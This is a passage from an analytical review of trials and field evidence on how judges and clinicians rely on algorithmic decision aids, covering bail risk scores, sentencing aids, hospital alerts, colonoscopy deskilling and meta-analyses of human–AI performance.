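These changes had no detectable effect on outcomes. New crimes followed 27% of unaided cases and 28% of aided ones, and missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly. Danser and colleagues offer two possible explanations, that the assessment did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in this county and that bail seldom changed anyone's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

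The trial's design cannot explain the missing benefit if that estimate is right. If those 5% are spread evenly over the cases, changing the decision for 13 people in every 100 would prevent less than one incident. Even if constant use of the aid doubled the number of changed decisions, they would prevent little more than one incident per 100 people.

### Did the aid affect later cases?

The trial's effect on decisions, by contrast, depends on how the judge reacts to seeing the aid in only half the cases. Imai and colleagues called their assumption of no interference reasonable because they had kept only first arrests. That prevents one hearing from affecting another through the same defendant, but the judge still remembers earlier hearings. Keeping only first arrests also omits from the data about a sixth of the hearings that could have shaped the judge's habits, since Greiner and colleagues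 counted 2,262 arrests in the trial's first year.

Imai and colleagues also ran a statistical test for spillover. The judge heard the 1,891 cases on 274 dates, about seven cases a day, and the data do not give the order within a day. The test therefore asks whether the aid's use on one hearing date affected decisions on the next:

1. For each case heard on an even-numbered date, find how much the judge had used the aid on the date before.
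2. Measure how well this predicts the harshness of the decision, allowing for whether the case itself had the aid.
3. Toss a coin for each case on the odd-numbered dates to create a fictional pattern of aided and unaided cases, and measure again.
4. Repeat the third step many times and see whether the real pattern predicts decisions better than the fictional ones.

It did not. About 71% of the fictional patterns did at least as well (p = 0.71).

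Imai and colleagues warned that the test might detect only a large effect. In their simulations, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect if going from no aided cases to only aided cases on the previous date multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. For a judge who would otherwise impose cash bail in 25% of cases, that would mean an increase to about 48%.

Raji and Liu object that every reshuffle leaves the judge's average exposure at about one half. This objection is convincing if the judge's reliance reflects long experience. After 900 cases, the previous day's seven make up less than 1% of that experience, so rearranging them will not noticeably change behaviour. The objection is less convincing if the judge mainly remembers recent days, because the share of aided cases varied widely from one date to the next and the test could in principle detect a reaction to that variation.

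In practice, the test would probably miss that reaction as well, because it measures whether decisions become harsher. A judge who relies more on this aid will be harsher in some cases and milder in others. Suppose responsiveness depended entirely on the previous date, and rose from 0 after a day without the aid to 0.37 after a day with it in every case. Cash bail in aided cases would increase by about 4 points, far less than the roughly 23 points needed for the test to detect an effect. The test's result is therefore almost no evidence for or against an effect of exposure.

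A test that measured agreement with the aid would be more sensitive. Raji and Liu made a first attempt by comparing the judge's exposure on each day with how often the judge agreed with the aid that day. The correlation was 0.26 for aided cases and −0.18 for unaided ones. Exposure also correlated with agreement on aided cases the next day, at 0.24.

The first two correlations may come from how the daily figures were calculated. Averaged over days, agreement was 70.1% for aided cases and 65.9% for unaided ones, 4 to 5 points lower than the rates over all cases. That could happen if days with no exposure, which had no aided cases, were counted as 0% agreement in the aided average, and days with full exposure were counted as 0% in the unaided average. Counting them this way would also produce correlations with the observed signs. The next-day correlation is harder to explain this way.

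### What half exposure could have hidden

In Raji and Liu's linear exposure model, the full effect is at most twice the effect measured in a trial with half exposure. In Dane County, the judge's responsiveness was about 0.19 at half exposure, so it could be at most about 0.37 at full exposure. At that limit, agreement would rise by about 11 points, from 70% to 81%, instead of by 5.6. Because the estimate of 5.6 is uncertain, the upper limit could be as high as 19 points. If frequent warnings instead made the judge less responsive, the increase under full exposure could be smaller than 5.6 points.

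Raji and Liu simulated two or three identical judges sharing the work, while keeping the real cases, recommendations, outcomes and division into aided and unaided cases. In one simulation, two judges each handled half of the aided cases. In another, one of the two judges handled all of them. Three judges split the aided cases either equally or in shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. In the unequal split, the first judge had the aid on about 90% of their cases. The simulated judges then changed some of the recorded decisions to match the aid, at a rate set by the chosen model.

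The estimated effect on decisions varied with how the judges shared the cases, by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The factor of ten is an implication of the model, not evidence of how judges behave.

The simulated judges were also far more responsive to the aid than the real judge. In the linear version, Raji and Liu assumed that a judge who always sees the aid always follows it. At half exposure, such a judge would have a responsiveness of at least 0.5, which is above both the 0.19 estimated from the trial and the top of its confidence interval. The all-or-nothing version does not fit the trial either, since it allows only a responsiveness of 0 or 1.

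The simulation also requires the decisions the judge would have made without the aid. Raji and Liu used the recorded decisions, but the judge had the aid in half the cases, and it had already influenced some of those decisions. As a result, the simulated judges disagreed with the aid in only 24.5% of aided cases, whereas the unaided cases suggest the figure should be about 30%. Raji and Liu acknowledge the problem and say they meant to illustrate the model, not to draw statistical conclusions.

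The data include only 154 non-white women. Cash bail was imposed on 17 of the 81 whose cases the judge decided without the aid, and on 6 of the 73 whose cases he decided with it. Changing one decision in the aided group would move its rate by 1.4 percentage points. Imai and colleagues did not estimate effects separately for white and non-white women because there were too few women in the data.

The simulations also measured how often decisions were correct, which typically changed about a tenth as much as the decisions themselves. A court could therefore badly misjudge how much an aid will change its decisions and still be roughly right that the aid will not improve them.

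### Randomizing clinicians and hospitals

A trial that assigns whole groups of clinicians to one condition does not need a model of exposure. Yao and colleagues (2021) used this design in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Electrocardiograms for Identification of Patients with Low Ejection Fraction*. Their aid checked routine electrocardiograms for signs that a patient's heart was pumping weakly, which doctors can confirm with an ultrasound scan. They randomized 120 primary-care teams, with 358 clinicians, so that half of the teams received the aid's results for their patients and half did not.

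The trial included 22,641 patients, and the aid flagged about 6% in each group. Clinicians who could see the flag ordered a scan for 49.6% of flagged patients, compared with 38.1% in the other group. Among all patients, 2.1% received a new diagnosis in the group whose clinicians could see the flag, compared with 1.6% in the other group.

Without the flag, 61.9% of flagged patients would have had no scan. The flag reduced that share by 11.5 percentage points, a responsiveness of about 0.19, which matches the Dane County judge's. The tasks are too different to infer anything about exposure from the match. Unlike the judge's figure, the clinicians' figure already describes people who see the aid's results for all their eligible patients, so a clinic that plans to use the aid this way doesn't need to adjust for exposure.

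No clinician worked under both conditions, so the design also rules out carryover into unaided work. Teammates had the same access, which limits sharing between conditions, although members of different teams might still talk.

The price is statistical precision. Patients of the same team tend to receive similar care, so each additional patient from a team adds less information than a patient from a new team would. The usual formula for the loss is

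design effect = 1 + (patients per group − 1) × correlation within groups

Yao and colleagues had about 189 patients per team. If the correlation between patients of the same team were 0.01, the design effect would be 2.9, and their 22,641 patients would give about as much precision as 7,900 patients randomized individually. Even a weak correlation therefore greatly reduces precision when teams are large.

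The GOLDEN BRIDGE II trial (2026) randomized 77 hospitals in China, with more than 21,000 stroke patients. The aid it tested helped doctors read brain scans, classify the cause of a stroke and choose treatment. Patients in the hospitals with the aid had fewer new strokes and other vascular events.

Randomizing hospitals also keeps clinicians in the two arms from sharing advice or competing for beds, as they can when they work in the same building. But it leaves fewer, larger clusters than randomizing clinicians does. With about 280 patients per hospital and the same correlation of 0.01, the design effect would be 3.8. Hospitals also differ in staffing, equipment and patients, and with 77 of them, chance can leave the two arms noticeably unequal.

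Neither design shows whether exposure matters, because no clinician in either trial saw the aid for half of their patients. A hospital that only wants to know the effect of full adoption does not need this information. To measure how wrong case-level trials are, a researcher would need to add a third group of clinicians who see the aid for a random half of their patients.

### Separate advisers for separate students

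A trial at Georgia State University randomized individual students but gave the two groups different advisers. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which tested an advising programme that combined an early-warning system with regular reviews of each student's degree plan and prompt help when problems appeared. Of 1,037 students who entered in 2016, 520 had specially trained advisers and 517 had ordinary ones. There were three specially trained advisers at a time, and five over the whole trial.

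After four years, students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher and about six more course credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. These differences were statistically significant.

As in the medical trials, no adviser worked under both conditions, but this trial cannot separate the effect of the early-warning system from the effect of the advisers who used it. If the three or so advisers in the programme were unusually good, students would have done better even if the system had been useless. To solve this, the trial would need more advisers, randomly assigned to use the system or not, rather than more students for the same advisers.

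The programme's advisers also had special training and followed a more intensive routine, so the results estimate the effect of the programme as a whole. Schechtman and colleagues could not obtain the system's past predictions and therefore could not calculate how often advisers followed them.

Schechtman and colleagues did find signs that the advisers' own knowledge mattered. Advisers chose from a list of 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counselling. For five of these, the choice was related to students' later results in ways that the information available to an algorithm did not explain. The advisers' notes mention money problems, career goals and personal circumstances. Schechtman and colleagues point out that expert judgment would require this pattern, but the pattern does not prove expert judgment, because advisers might have noticed only who was already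 likely to do well or badly.

Georgia State was the only one of the trial's eleven institutions with significant gains. Its advisers may have made better use of the programme, or the result may be due to chance. If the programme had no effect anywhere, and each institution had a 2.5% chance of a significant positive result on a given outcome, at least one of the eleven would have such a result about 24% of the time.

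### What a court with one judge can do

A court with one judge can't randomize judges, but it can change how often that judge sees the aid and record what happens. Dane County did this without planning it as an experiment. According to a county memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the court would start printing the assessment for every eligible person in custody on 3 January 2020. The share of cases in which the judge saw the assessment therefore rose from one half to nearly all within a day.

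If recent exposure increases reliance, the judge should have agreed with the aid more often in aided cases after the switch than before it. There was little time to observe this, because the COVID-19 shutdown came in March 2020, according to a timeline by the research organization MDRC (2023). At the arrest rate in the interim report, about ten weeks would have produced about 430 hearings. That many hearings would give a good chance of detecting an increase in agreement from 75.5% to 81%, the largest that the linear model allows at the central estimate, but not an increase half that size.

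The comparison would test only some versions of the exposure effect. In Raji and Liu's formula, reliance depends on the share of all earlier cases with the aid. After two and a half years with the aid in half of cases, ten weeks of constant use would raise that share only to about 54%, and agreement would hardly change. In Wang and Baiocchi's models, older cases gradually lose their influence. At the rate of forgetting they use as an example, the judge would adapt within days, and the increase in agreement would be visible just as quickly.

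There would also be no unaided cases after the switch. If the kinds of arrests changed in January, or a different commissioner took over, agreement might change for reasons unrelated to exposure. The county had already changed other parts of its pretrial system during the trial, including text-message court reminders and the use of citations in place of arrests. These changes affected aided and unaided cases alike while the lottery was running, but they could distort a comparison between years.

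A planned version could reduce this problem. The court could randomly assign each month a low or high share of aided cases, such as a quarter or three quarters. Researchers could then compare aided with unaided cases within each month and see whether the gap in agreement was wider in months with more aided cases. A month would have to be long enough for the judge's habits to change, and a judge who adapts over years would still look unaffected.

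## Evidence from aids in routine use

Trials usually end too soon to show whether decision makers come to rely on an aid more or less over the years. Records of routine use can show this, because a court that adopts a risk score normally applies it to every eligible case for years, and its judges are accountable for the results. But courts don't assign the score to cases at random. They usually introduce it for every case on the same day, often as part of a wider reform. The Kentucky law that changed how judges used risk scores in 2011 also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. If fewer people accused of minor offences then came before judges, bail decisions would have become harsher on average even if judges had decided each case as before.

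Researchers compare changes in cases where the aid applies with changes in cases where it does not. If the share of lenient decisions rises by 20 percentage points in the first group and by 5 in the second, they attribute the other 15 to the aid. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the aid.

### Kentucky

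*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) applied the method to about 131,000 bail decisions made in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. In Kentucky, a court officer describes each arrested person to a judge over the telephone, and the judge sets bail within minutes. Until June 2011, the officer could choose whether to pass on a risk level of low, moderate or high, and the level came with no recommendation. A new law then required judges to consider the level, and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give a short reason, such as "flight risk".

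People at high risk received no recommendation, so they served as the comparison group. Among people at low or moderate risk, the share released without money bail started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points relative to that group. Albright excluded the offences affected by the new citation rule, and the formula for the score did not change during the period.

Some of the increase could have come from judges hearing risk levels that officers had previously left out. To separate this effect from that of the recommendation, Albright compared people who scored just below the high-risk cutoff with people just above it. After the law, those below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Before the law, when the cutoff changed only the label, the gap was 6.5 points. The recommendation therefore added about 6 points, compared with a release rate of 16% among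 people just above the cutoff. Albright estimates that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation alone increased release without money bail near the cutoff by 30–40%.

That is a large effect for advice that gave most judges no new information about the defendant. Albright attributes it to reduced liability, since a judge can point to the state's recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. An aid that researchers are still testing protects judges less from blame than a recommendation written into law, so a trial could underestimate how much judges will follow the aid once it is official.

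The Kentucky figures also allow a rough estimate of responsiveness. Judges would have required money from about 69% of the people for whom the law recommended leniency, and they changed their decision for 15%, so responsiveness was about 0.22 (15/69). It was 0.19 in the Dane County trial, where the judge saw the aid in only half the cases. The similarity is weak evidence that exposure makes no difference, because Kentucky's recommendations always favoured release and had the legislature's support.

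A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) nevertheless concludes that risk assessment had little or no effect on incarceration in either Kentucky or Virginia. This is compatible with Albright's result. Some people pay their bail and go home, so a change in the type of bail does not always change who is in jail.

### Virginia

Virginia introduced its sentencing aid in July 2002. It covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would normally go to jail or prison under the state's guidelines. For roughly the quarter with the lowest risk scores, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment. Judges could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, because the original guideline sentence remained acceptable.

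Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. These people were alike in age, record and offence, but only those below the cutoff got the tick. Those with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Judges diverted 44% of the people recommended for diversion and 16% of the others. The 44% figure overstates the aid's influence, since judges would have diverted some of those people without a recommendation.

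Stevenson and Doleac then compared eligible offenders with ineligible ones before and after 2002. Average incarceration and sentence length had not changed, even though the aid could only recommend milder punishment. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning and become harsher with people who did not receive one. A separate aid for sex offences could only authorize longer sentences, yet sentences for rape became about 24% shorter after its introduction. This was apparently because judges felt safer being lenient with people who had low scores.

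If an aid leaves a box empty when the score is high, judges in a trial that hides the aid for half the cases must be able to tell a high score from a hidden one. A judge who confuses the two will be too harsh in the unaided cases, which then no longer show what she would have done without the aid.

Many of the judges' overrides had little to do with predicting crime. Offenders under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older offenders with the same score and guideline sentence, even though youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. Courts have long treated the young as less blameworthy. An experimenter who scored these decisions against later convictions would call them underreliance, but the judges may have understood the risk and decided something else mattered more. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable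 gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration, which they attribute to this kind of discretion.

In routine use, only about 70% of the nonviolent offenders who appeared eligible had a risk assessment on file. Part of the gap comes from imperfect data on eligibility, but court staff also skipped some assessments, particularly when the prosecutor had already agreed a fixed sentence with the defence. A study that uses only completed assessments therefore leaves out many cases in which the judge had little left to decide.

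### Differences between judges

Stevenson and Doleac cite a survey of Virginia judges in which half said they always or almost always considered the risk assessment, while 38% said they relied primarily on their own experience. One remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found the same division in judges' attitudes, and highly variable use of the aid in the sentencing data.

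Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the aid changed racial disparities statewide. But among the half of judges who seemed most responsive to the cutoff, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because these judges more often excused a high score when the defendant was white. Stevenson and Doleac call the result a red flag but hesitate to generalize from it, because judges who respond more to the aid may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

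Judges also differ in how well they override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other judges did at least as well as the algorithm.

A trial with one or two judges could therefore have found almost any effect, depending on who took part. More cases would only have given a more precise measure of those judges' habits.

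### How reliance changed over the years

In Virginia, the difference in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years. It was smaller when Stevenson and Doleac moved their two-year window forward by one year, and in most later periods they could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017, when the data end. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges paid attention to the aid at first because of training and its novelty, or that they tried it and did not find it useful.

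The decline is not clear evidence of either, because other things changed too. On 1 July 2004, just as the decline began, the state raised the cutoff by three points, so some people with higher scores now received the tick. Stevenson and Doleac say that this affected too few people to evaluate, which makes it an unlikely explanation for the whole decline. The state revised the aid again in 2013. Judges also retire, so the average could have fallen over fifteen years partly because new judges never trusted the aid, and not only because longer-serving judges stopped trusting it.

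Elsewhere the effect faded sooner. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants just before and just after a large Texas county introduced risk assessment overnight. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. A six-week trial there would have found the benefit but missed its disappearance. In Kentucky, Stevenson's earlier study of the 2011 law (2018) found that judges drifted back towards their previous habits.

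Reliance can also change for reasons unrelated to experience with the aid. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Judges in a study know that researchers are watching them. If being watched affects them in a similar way, they may follow the aid more closely during the study than afterwards.

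Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on AI in judicial decisions and conclude that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite Viljoen and colleagues' meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found lower incarceration where courts used such tools (odds ratio 0.63). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, but it would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to 39%. A better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The review does not discuss Albright's 15-point increase or the short-lived effects that Sloan and colleagues found.

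Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of overreliance in the courts, and suggest that the declining influence of Virginia's aid should calm fears of automation bias. This suggestion goes too far, because adherence rates cannot show whether judges defer to the aid in the wrong cases. A judge who defers in only a fifth of disagreements may still do so in cases where she should have overruled it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's call for more studies that follow judges over time is easier to agree with, because the evidence of decline comes from only a few places.

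### Which way does exposure push?

Raji and Liu's formulas give different predictions for a judge who works without an aid for years and then gets one for every case. The share of her past cases that had the aid rises slowly from zero, so in the exposure version she should follow it more each year. In the capacity version she should follow it less, because warnings make up a growing share of her experience. In the low-trust version she should also follow it less, because errors make up a growing share.

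The court evidence suggests a decline, which counts against the exposure version as a general rule but doesn't establish either of the others. Capacity is an unlikely explanation in Virginia, where the aid added one box to a sheet that judges already received. Low trust is more plausible, because judges may see some diverted offenders return to court but never learn which prisoners they could safely have diverted.

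Alternatively, the novelty may have worn off. Reliance would then depend on the time since the launch, not on how many cases the judge has seen with the aid. A trial that showed the aid on half of each judge's cases would not be biased by the half exposure, because reliance would fade as quickly as in full deployment. The trial's estimate would be wrong only if the trial ended too soon to capture that decline.

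Court records could help separate these explanations. If experience with the aid reduces reliance on it, reliance should fall sooner among judges with heavy caseloads than among colleagues who received the aid on the same day but hear few cases. If novelty is responsible, reliance should fall at the same rate in both groups.

### Hospital alerts

Hospital software can produce far more warnings than a court form, and in hospitals the number of warnings does seem to affect how clinicians respond. In Ancker and colleagues' records from New York, described earlier, clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more appeared in a visit, but not when they had more patients. Acceptance also fell by about 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

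Ancker and colleagues also followed clinicians' responses to a newly introduced alert and found no evidence of a decline over time. Alert fatigue can mean that clinicians skip the fifth reminder of a visit, or that they care less about every reminder after a year of them. These records support only the first meaning. A trial that halves the number of reminders per visit could therefore overstate how often clinicians will accept them in full deployment, and running the trial for longer would not correct the error.

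False alarms are a third possible cause, and the hardest to judge from these data. Wong and colleagues evaluated a widely used sepsis model on hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, but they did not measure how staff responded.

The evidence therefore favours repetition over workload as the explanation, at least for reminders in primary care, but it does not settle the role of false alarms. Both studies are also old for this field, and the software they describe may have changed since.

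### Colonoscopy and lost skill

An aid can also change unaided work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths on the video screen. They compared the three months before the centres introduced the AI with the three months after, when the examination date determined whether doctors used it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

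| Period and condition | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, aided | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection in unaided examinations fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the whole fall, Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect λ was −6 points.

The table also shows how lost skill affects a trial that uses the same doctors as their own control. Detection with the AI was about 3 points lower than the doctors' detection before the AI arrived. A comparison within the second period alone, 25.3% with the AI against 22.4% without it, would suggest that the AI raised detection by about 3 points. The two estimates differ by 6 points because unaided detection fell by that much between the periods.

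Neither of those 3-point differences is statistically significant, so the numbers illustrate the problem better than they measure this AI's benefit. There are also good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill:

- The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first. Doctors in a hurry may find fewer adenomas with or without AI.
- No group of doctors went through the same months without the AI, so a change in the patients could have lowered detection too. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but patients differ in other ways.
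- All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. It would be surprising if people with that much practice lost much ability in three months. They may instead have paid less attention on days without the AI, which would be easier to reverse.

Whether the doctors lost ability or only attention doesn't affect the trial's estimate, because both lower the unaided results, but it matters a great deal to a hospital worried about the AI breaking down. If a rise in workload instead lowered detection equally with and without the AI, the 3-point comparison within the second period would still be fair, but the comparison with the earlier months would be misleading.

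### Trial and rollout side by side

The clearest test of whether a trial predicts routine use would follow the same aid and the same people through both. Dane County meets most of these conditions, since the court randomized its risk assessment for 30 months and then printed it for every eligible person in custody. The Polish centres followed the reverse order, with a period of ordinary work and then one in which the same doctors switched between aided and unaided days.

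A hospital planning a trial could combine trial and routine-use evidence at little cost. It would record decisions for several months before anyone sees the aid, run the trial, and keep recording after the aid becomes standard. The early records would show whether unaided work deteriorated during the trial, and the later records would show whether reliance changed once every case had the aid. The hospital would also need records from a similar hospital without the aid. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effects of a busy winter for lost skill, or the effects of a change in patients for growing trust in the aid.

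## Reviews of the trials: which designs are used and what they can support

Most trials end long before using an aid could become routine. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials from 246 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026 to find out how researchers design them. Every trial compared aided with unaided decisions and had each person make several decisions. Just over half (149) concerned medicine. Only 68 took place in real workplaces, and the other 206 used laboratory tasks or written cases.

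### How many trials each problem affects

| Design | Trials |
|---|---|
| Each person always has the aid or never has it | 124 |
| Each person works with and without the aid in turn (crossover) | 65 |
| Lots for each case, or for blocks of cases | 52 |
| Lots for whole groups of people, such as hospitals | 11 |
| The same cases first without the aid and then with it, with no lots | 21 |
| Not specified | 1 |

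The bias derived in the formal models for case-level randomization applies to the 52 trials (19%) in the third row. Nearly half the trials avoid it because they kept each participant in one condition throughout. Of these, 124 randomized individuals and 8 randomized groups.

The problem may be more common in hospitals than these totals indicate. Wang and Baiocchi write that trials of clinical aids often randomize patients, which is easy because the software can show the aid only for, say, even-numbered patient records. Giving each physician a personal schedule takes more programming.

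Carryover into unaided cases could affect more trials, 118 in all (43%): the 52 case-level trials, the 65 crossovers and one crossover among the group trials. The 21 before-and-after trials may also be at risk if people saw the aid's advice on one case before giving their first answer on the next, which would bring the total to 139, about half. The risk varies, since a long washout can protect a crossover but is impossible in a trial that mixes aided and unaided cases within an hour.

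Brief exposure may be a problem in most of the trials. The median number of decisions per person was 28 overall, 25 in trials that randomized people, and 51 in trials that randomized cases, where people typically see the aid about half the time. Either way, a typical participant saw the aid about 25 times at most. That is enough if habits form as fast as in Wang and Baiocchi's numerical example, where the memory of exposure is nearly complete after 20 cases, but far too few if habits change over years, as they seem to have done among Virginia's judges. Only 51 trials (19%) examined whether the aid's effect changed with use or lingered after people lost the aid.

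Switching every case-level trial to decision-maker-level randomization would not be a simple solution, because many of these trials have few decision makers. The median case-level trial had only 27.5, compared with 100.5 in trials that randomized people, so switching would leave about 14 in each group. In the earlier example of judges with different detention habits, it took 13 judges per group to bring the random error down to the size of the bias.

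These counts depend on one AI tool, Elicit, and one human reader, Wang. Elicit searched for papers, screened them and extracted the details. Wang then checked the 289 papers it had accepted, removed 43, and corrected the type of design 95 times, the unit of randomization 64 times and the total number of decisions 137 times. Nobody reports checking the papers Elicit rejected, so the number of missing trials is unknown.

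Reaching the figure of 51 trials took 36 corrections to the software's answers, 22 from "no" to "yes" and 14 from "yes" to "no". If all of these concern trials in the final count, the software alone would have found 43 trials, 14 of them wrongly, and missed 22 of the 51. A second human reader might have changed the figure again. But even if the true number were twice as high, most trials would still not have addressed the question.

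### Two measures, two rankings

Raees and Papangelis examined 22 papers that tested whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Seven of the papers used a simulated aid, whose errors may be easier or harder to spot than a real model's.

In 20 of the 22 papers, people had to answer before they saw the advice. Veterinary radiologists who worked this way were about a quarter as responsive to the advice as those who saw it at once. Most of these measurements may therefore come from a procedure that weakens the response it is meant to measure.

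The papers do not agree on what to count, either. Ten use the literal definition of overreliance from the first section, which counts every final decision that repeats the aid's mistake. Ten others follow Schemmer and colleagues and leave out cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice. Suppose a physician tries two aids, and each gives her wrong advice on 20 patients:

| Patients with wrong advice | Aid A | Aid B |
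|---|---|---|
| Her first answer was already wrong, and she kept it | 12 | 4 |
| Her first answer was right, and she switched to the wrong one | 2 | 8 |
| Her first answer was right, and she kept it | 6 | 8 |
| **Wrong advice that matches her final decision** | **14 of 20 (70%)** | **12 of 20 (60%)** |
| **Right first answers that she gave up** | **2 of 8 (25%)** | **8 of 16 (50%)** |

Aid A causes more overreliance than Aid B by the first measure and less by the second. The rankings differ because Aid A tends to make the same mistakes as the physician, so she often agrees with its bad advice without being influenced by it. The second measure is closer to the harm the advice did, which was 2 spoiled decisions with Aid A and 8 with Aid B. But it does not reflect a weakness of Aid A, which cannot alert her to mistakes they share.

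Raees and Papangelis use "overreliance" in two senses. Their main text uses the literal definition, but the formula in their appendix counts only right first answers that people changed to wrong ones. The formula then divides that count by all the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed, including those where the advice was right, which gives a third measure. A figure of "30% overreliance" may therefore mean quite different things in two papers.

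### Better than whom?

Whether an aid seems to help can depend on the comparison used. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperformed about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

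Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for both:

| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Change against people alone | +14 points | +9 points |
| Change against the better of the two | −4 points | +9 points |

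For the hotel reviews, it is accurate to say either that AI raises people's accuracy by 14 points or that people lower the AI's accuracy by 4. The same kind of result can be described in two ways for the emergency physician in the first section. At a responsiveness of 0.5, she decides 80 cases correctly, 6 more than she would alone and 6 fewer than the aid would.

The right comparison depends on whether the software could decide alone. A court that must leave bail to a judge needs to know whether the judge does better with the aid than without it. A travel website could let the software remove fake reviews, so it should also test whether human moderators using the software do better than the software alone. Where the right answers are known, a trial of a fixed aid can make both comparisons with almost no extra work, because the software has already recorded what it would have recommended.

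Both averages have statistical problems. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which may mean that some disappointing results were never published, so 0.64 may be too high. The other comparison slightly underrates people working with AI, because the better of two measured scores tends to be high partly by chance. If people alone and the AI were truly equal, and researchers tested 45 people working alone, the better score would be too high by about 0.06 standard deviations on average, which could explain only part of the 0.23.

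The average also depends on which tasks researchers chose. The combination of people and AI beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on tasks where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 on tasks where the AI was better. The average of −0.23 is about what would result if people were better at 31% of the tasks and the AI at 69%. If researchers had chosen a set of tasks in which people were better at more than 54%, the average would have been positive without any change in how people use AI.

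Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The type of data and task also made a significant difference. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in nearly all the trials of decision aids, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text, the combination did better by 0.19, though this gain is based on 34 results and could be due to chance. The type of experimental design was associated with the size of the gain over people alone (p = 0.029), but not with the difference from the better of the two. Explanations, displays of the AI's confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference to either comparison.

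In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a similar review of studies on generative AI, carried out and kept up to date by AI agents. By late October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

The pattern is the same as in 2024, but this time the two figures come from largely different experiments, because only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. The review excludes simple predictive models and simulated aids, so it provides little evidence about the kind of risk scores judges use. Humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

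Some other findings changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2026, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and crowd workers gained less than other participants. Neither difference was significant in 2024. Newer AI systems may give better explanations, but the newer experiments may also differ from the older ones in ways unrelated to explanations.

### Why comparing studies does not isolate a design choice

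Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, attribute the poor 2024 average partly to the design of the experiments. They checked whether participants in the same 74 papers' experiments had a chance to learn. The typical study had one session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Thirty trials is close to the median of 28 in Wang and Baiocchi's review, although the two sets of studies come from mostly different years.

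Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. In those conditions, the combination did better than the better of the two by 0.12 standard deviations, and in the others it did worse by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper among studies in which the AI explained its advice:

| Studies with explanations | Results | Combination against the better of the two |
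|---|---|---|
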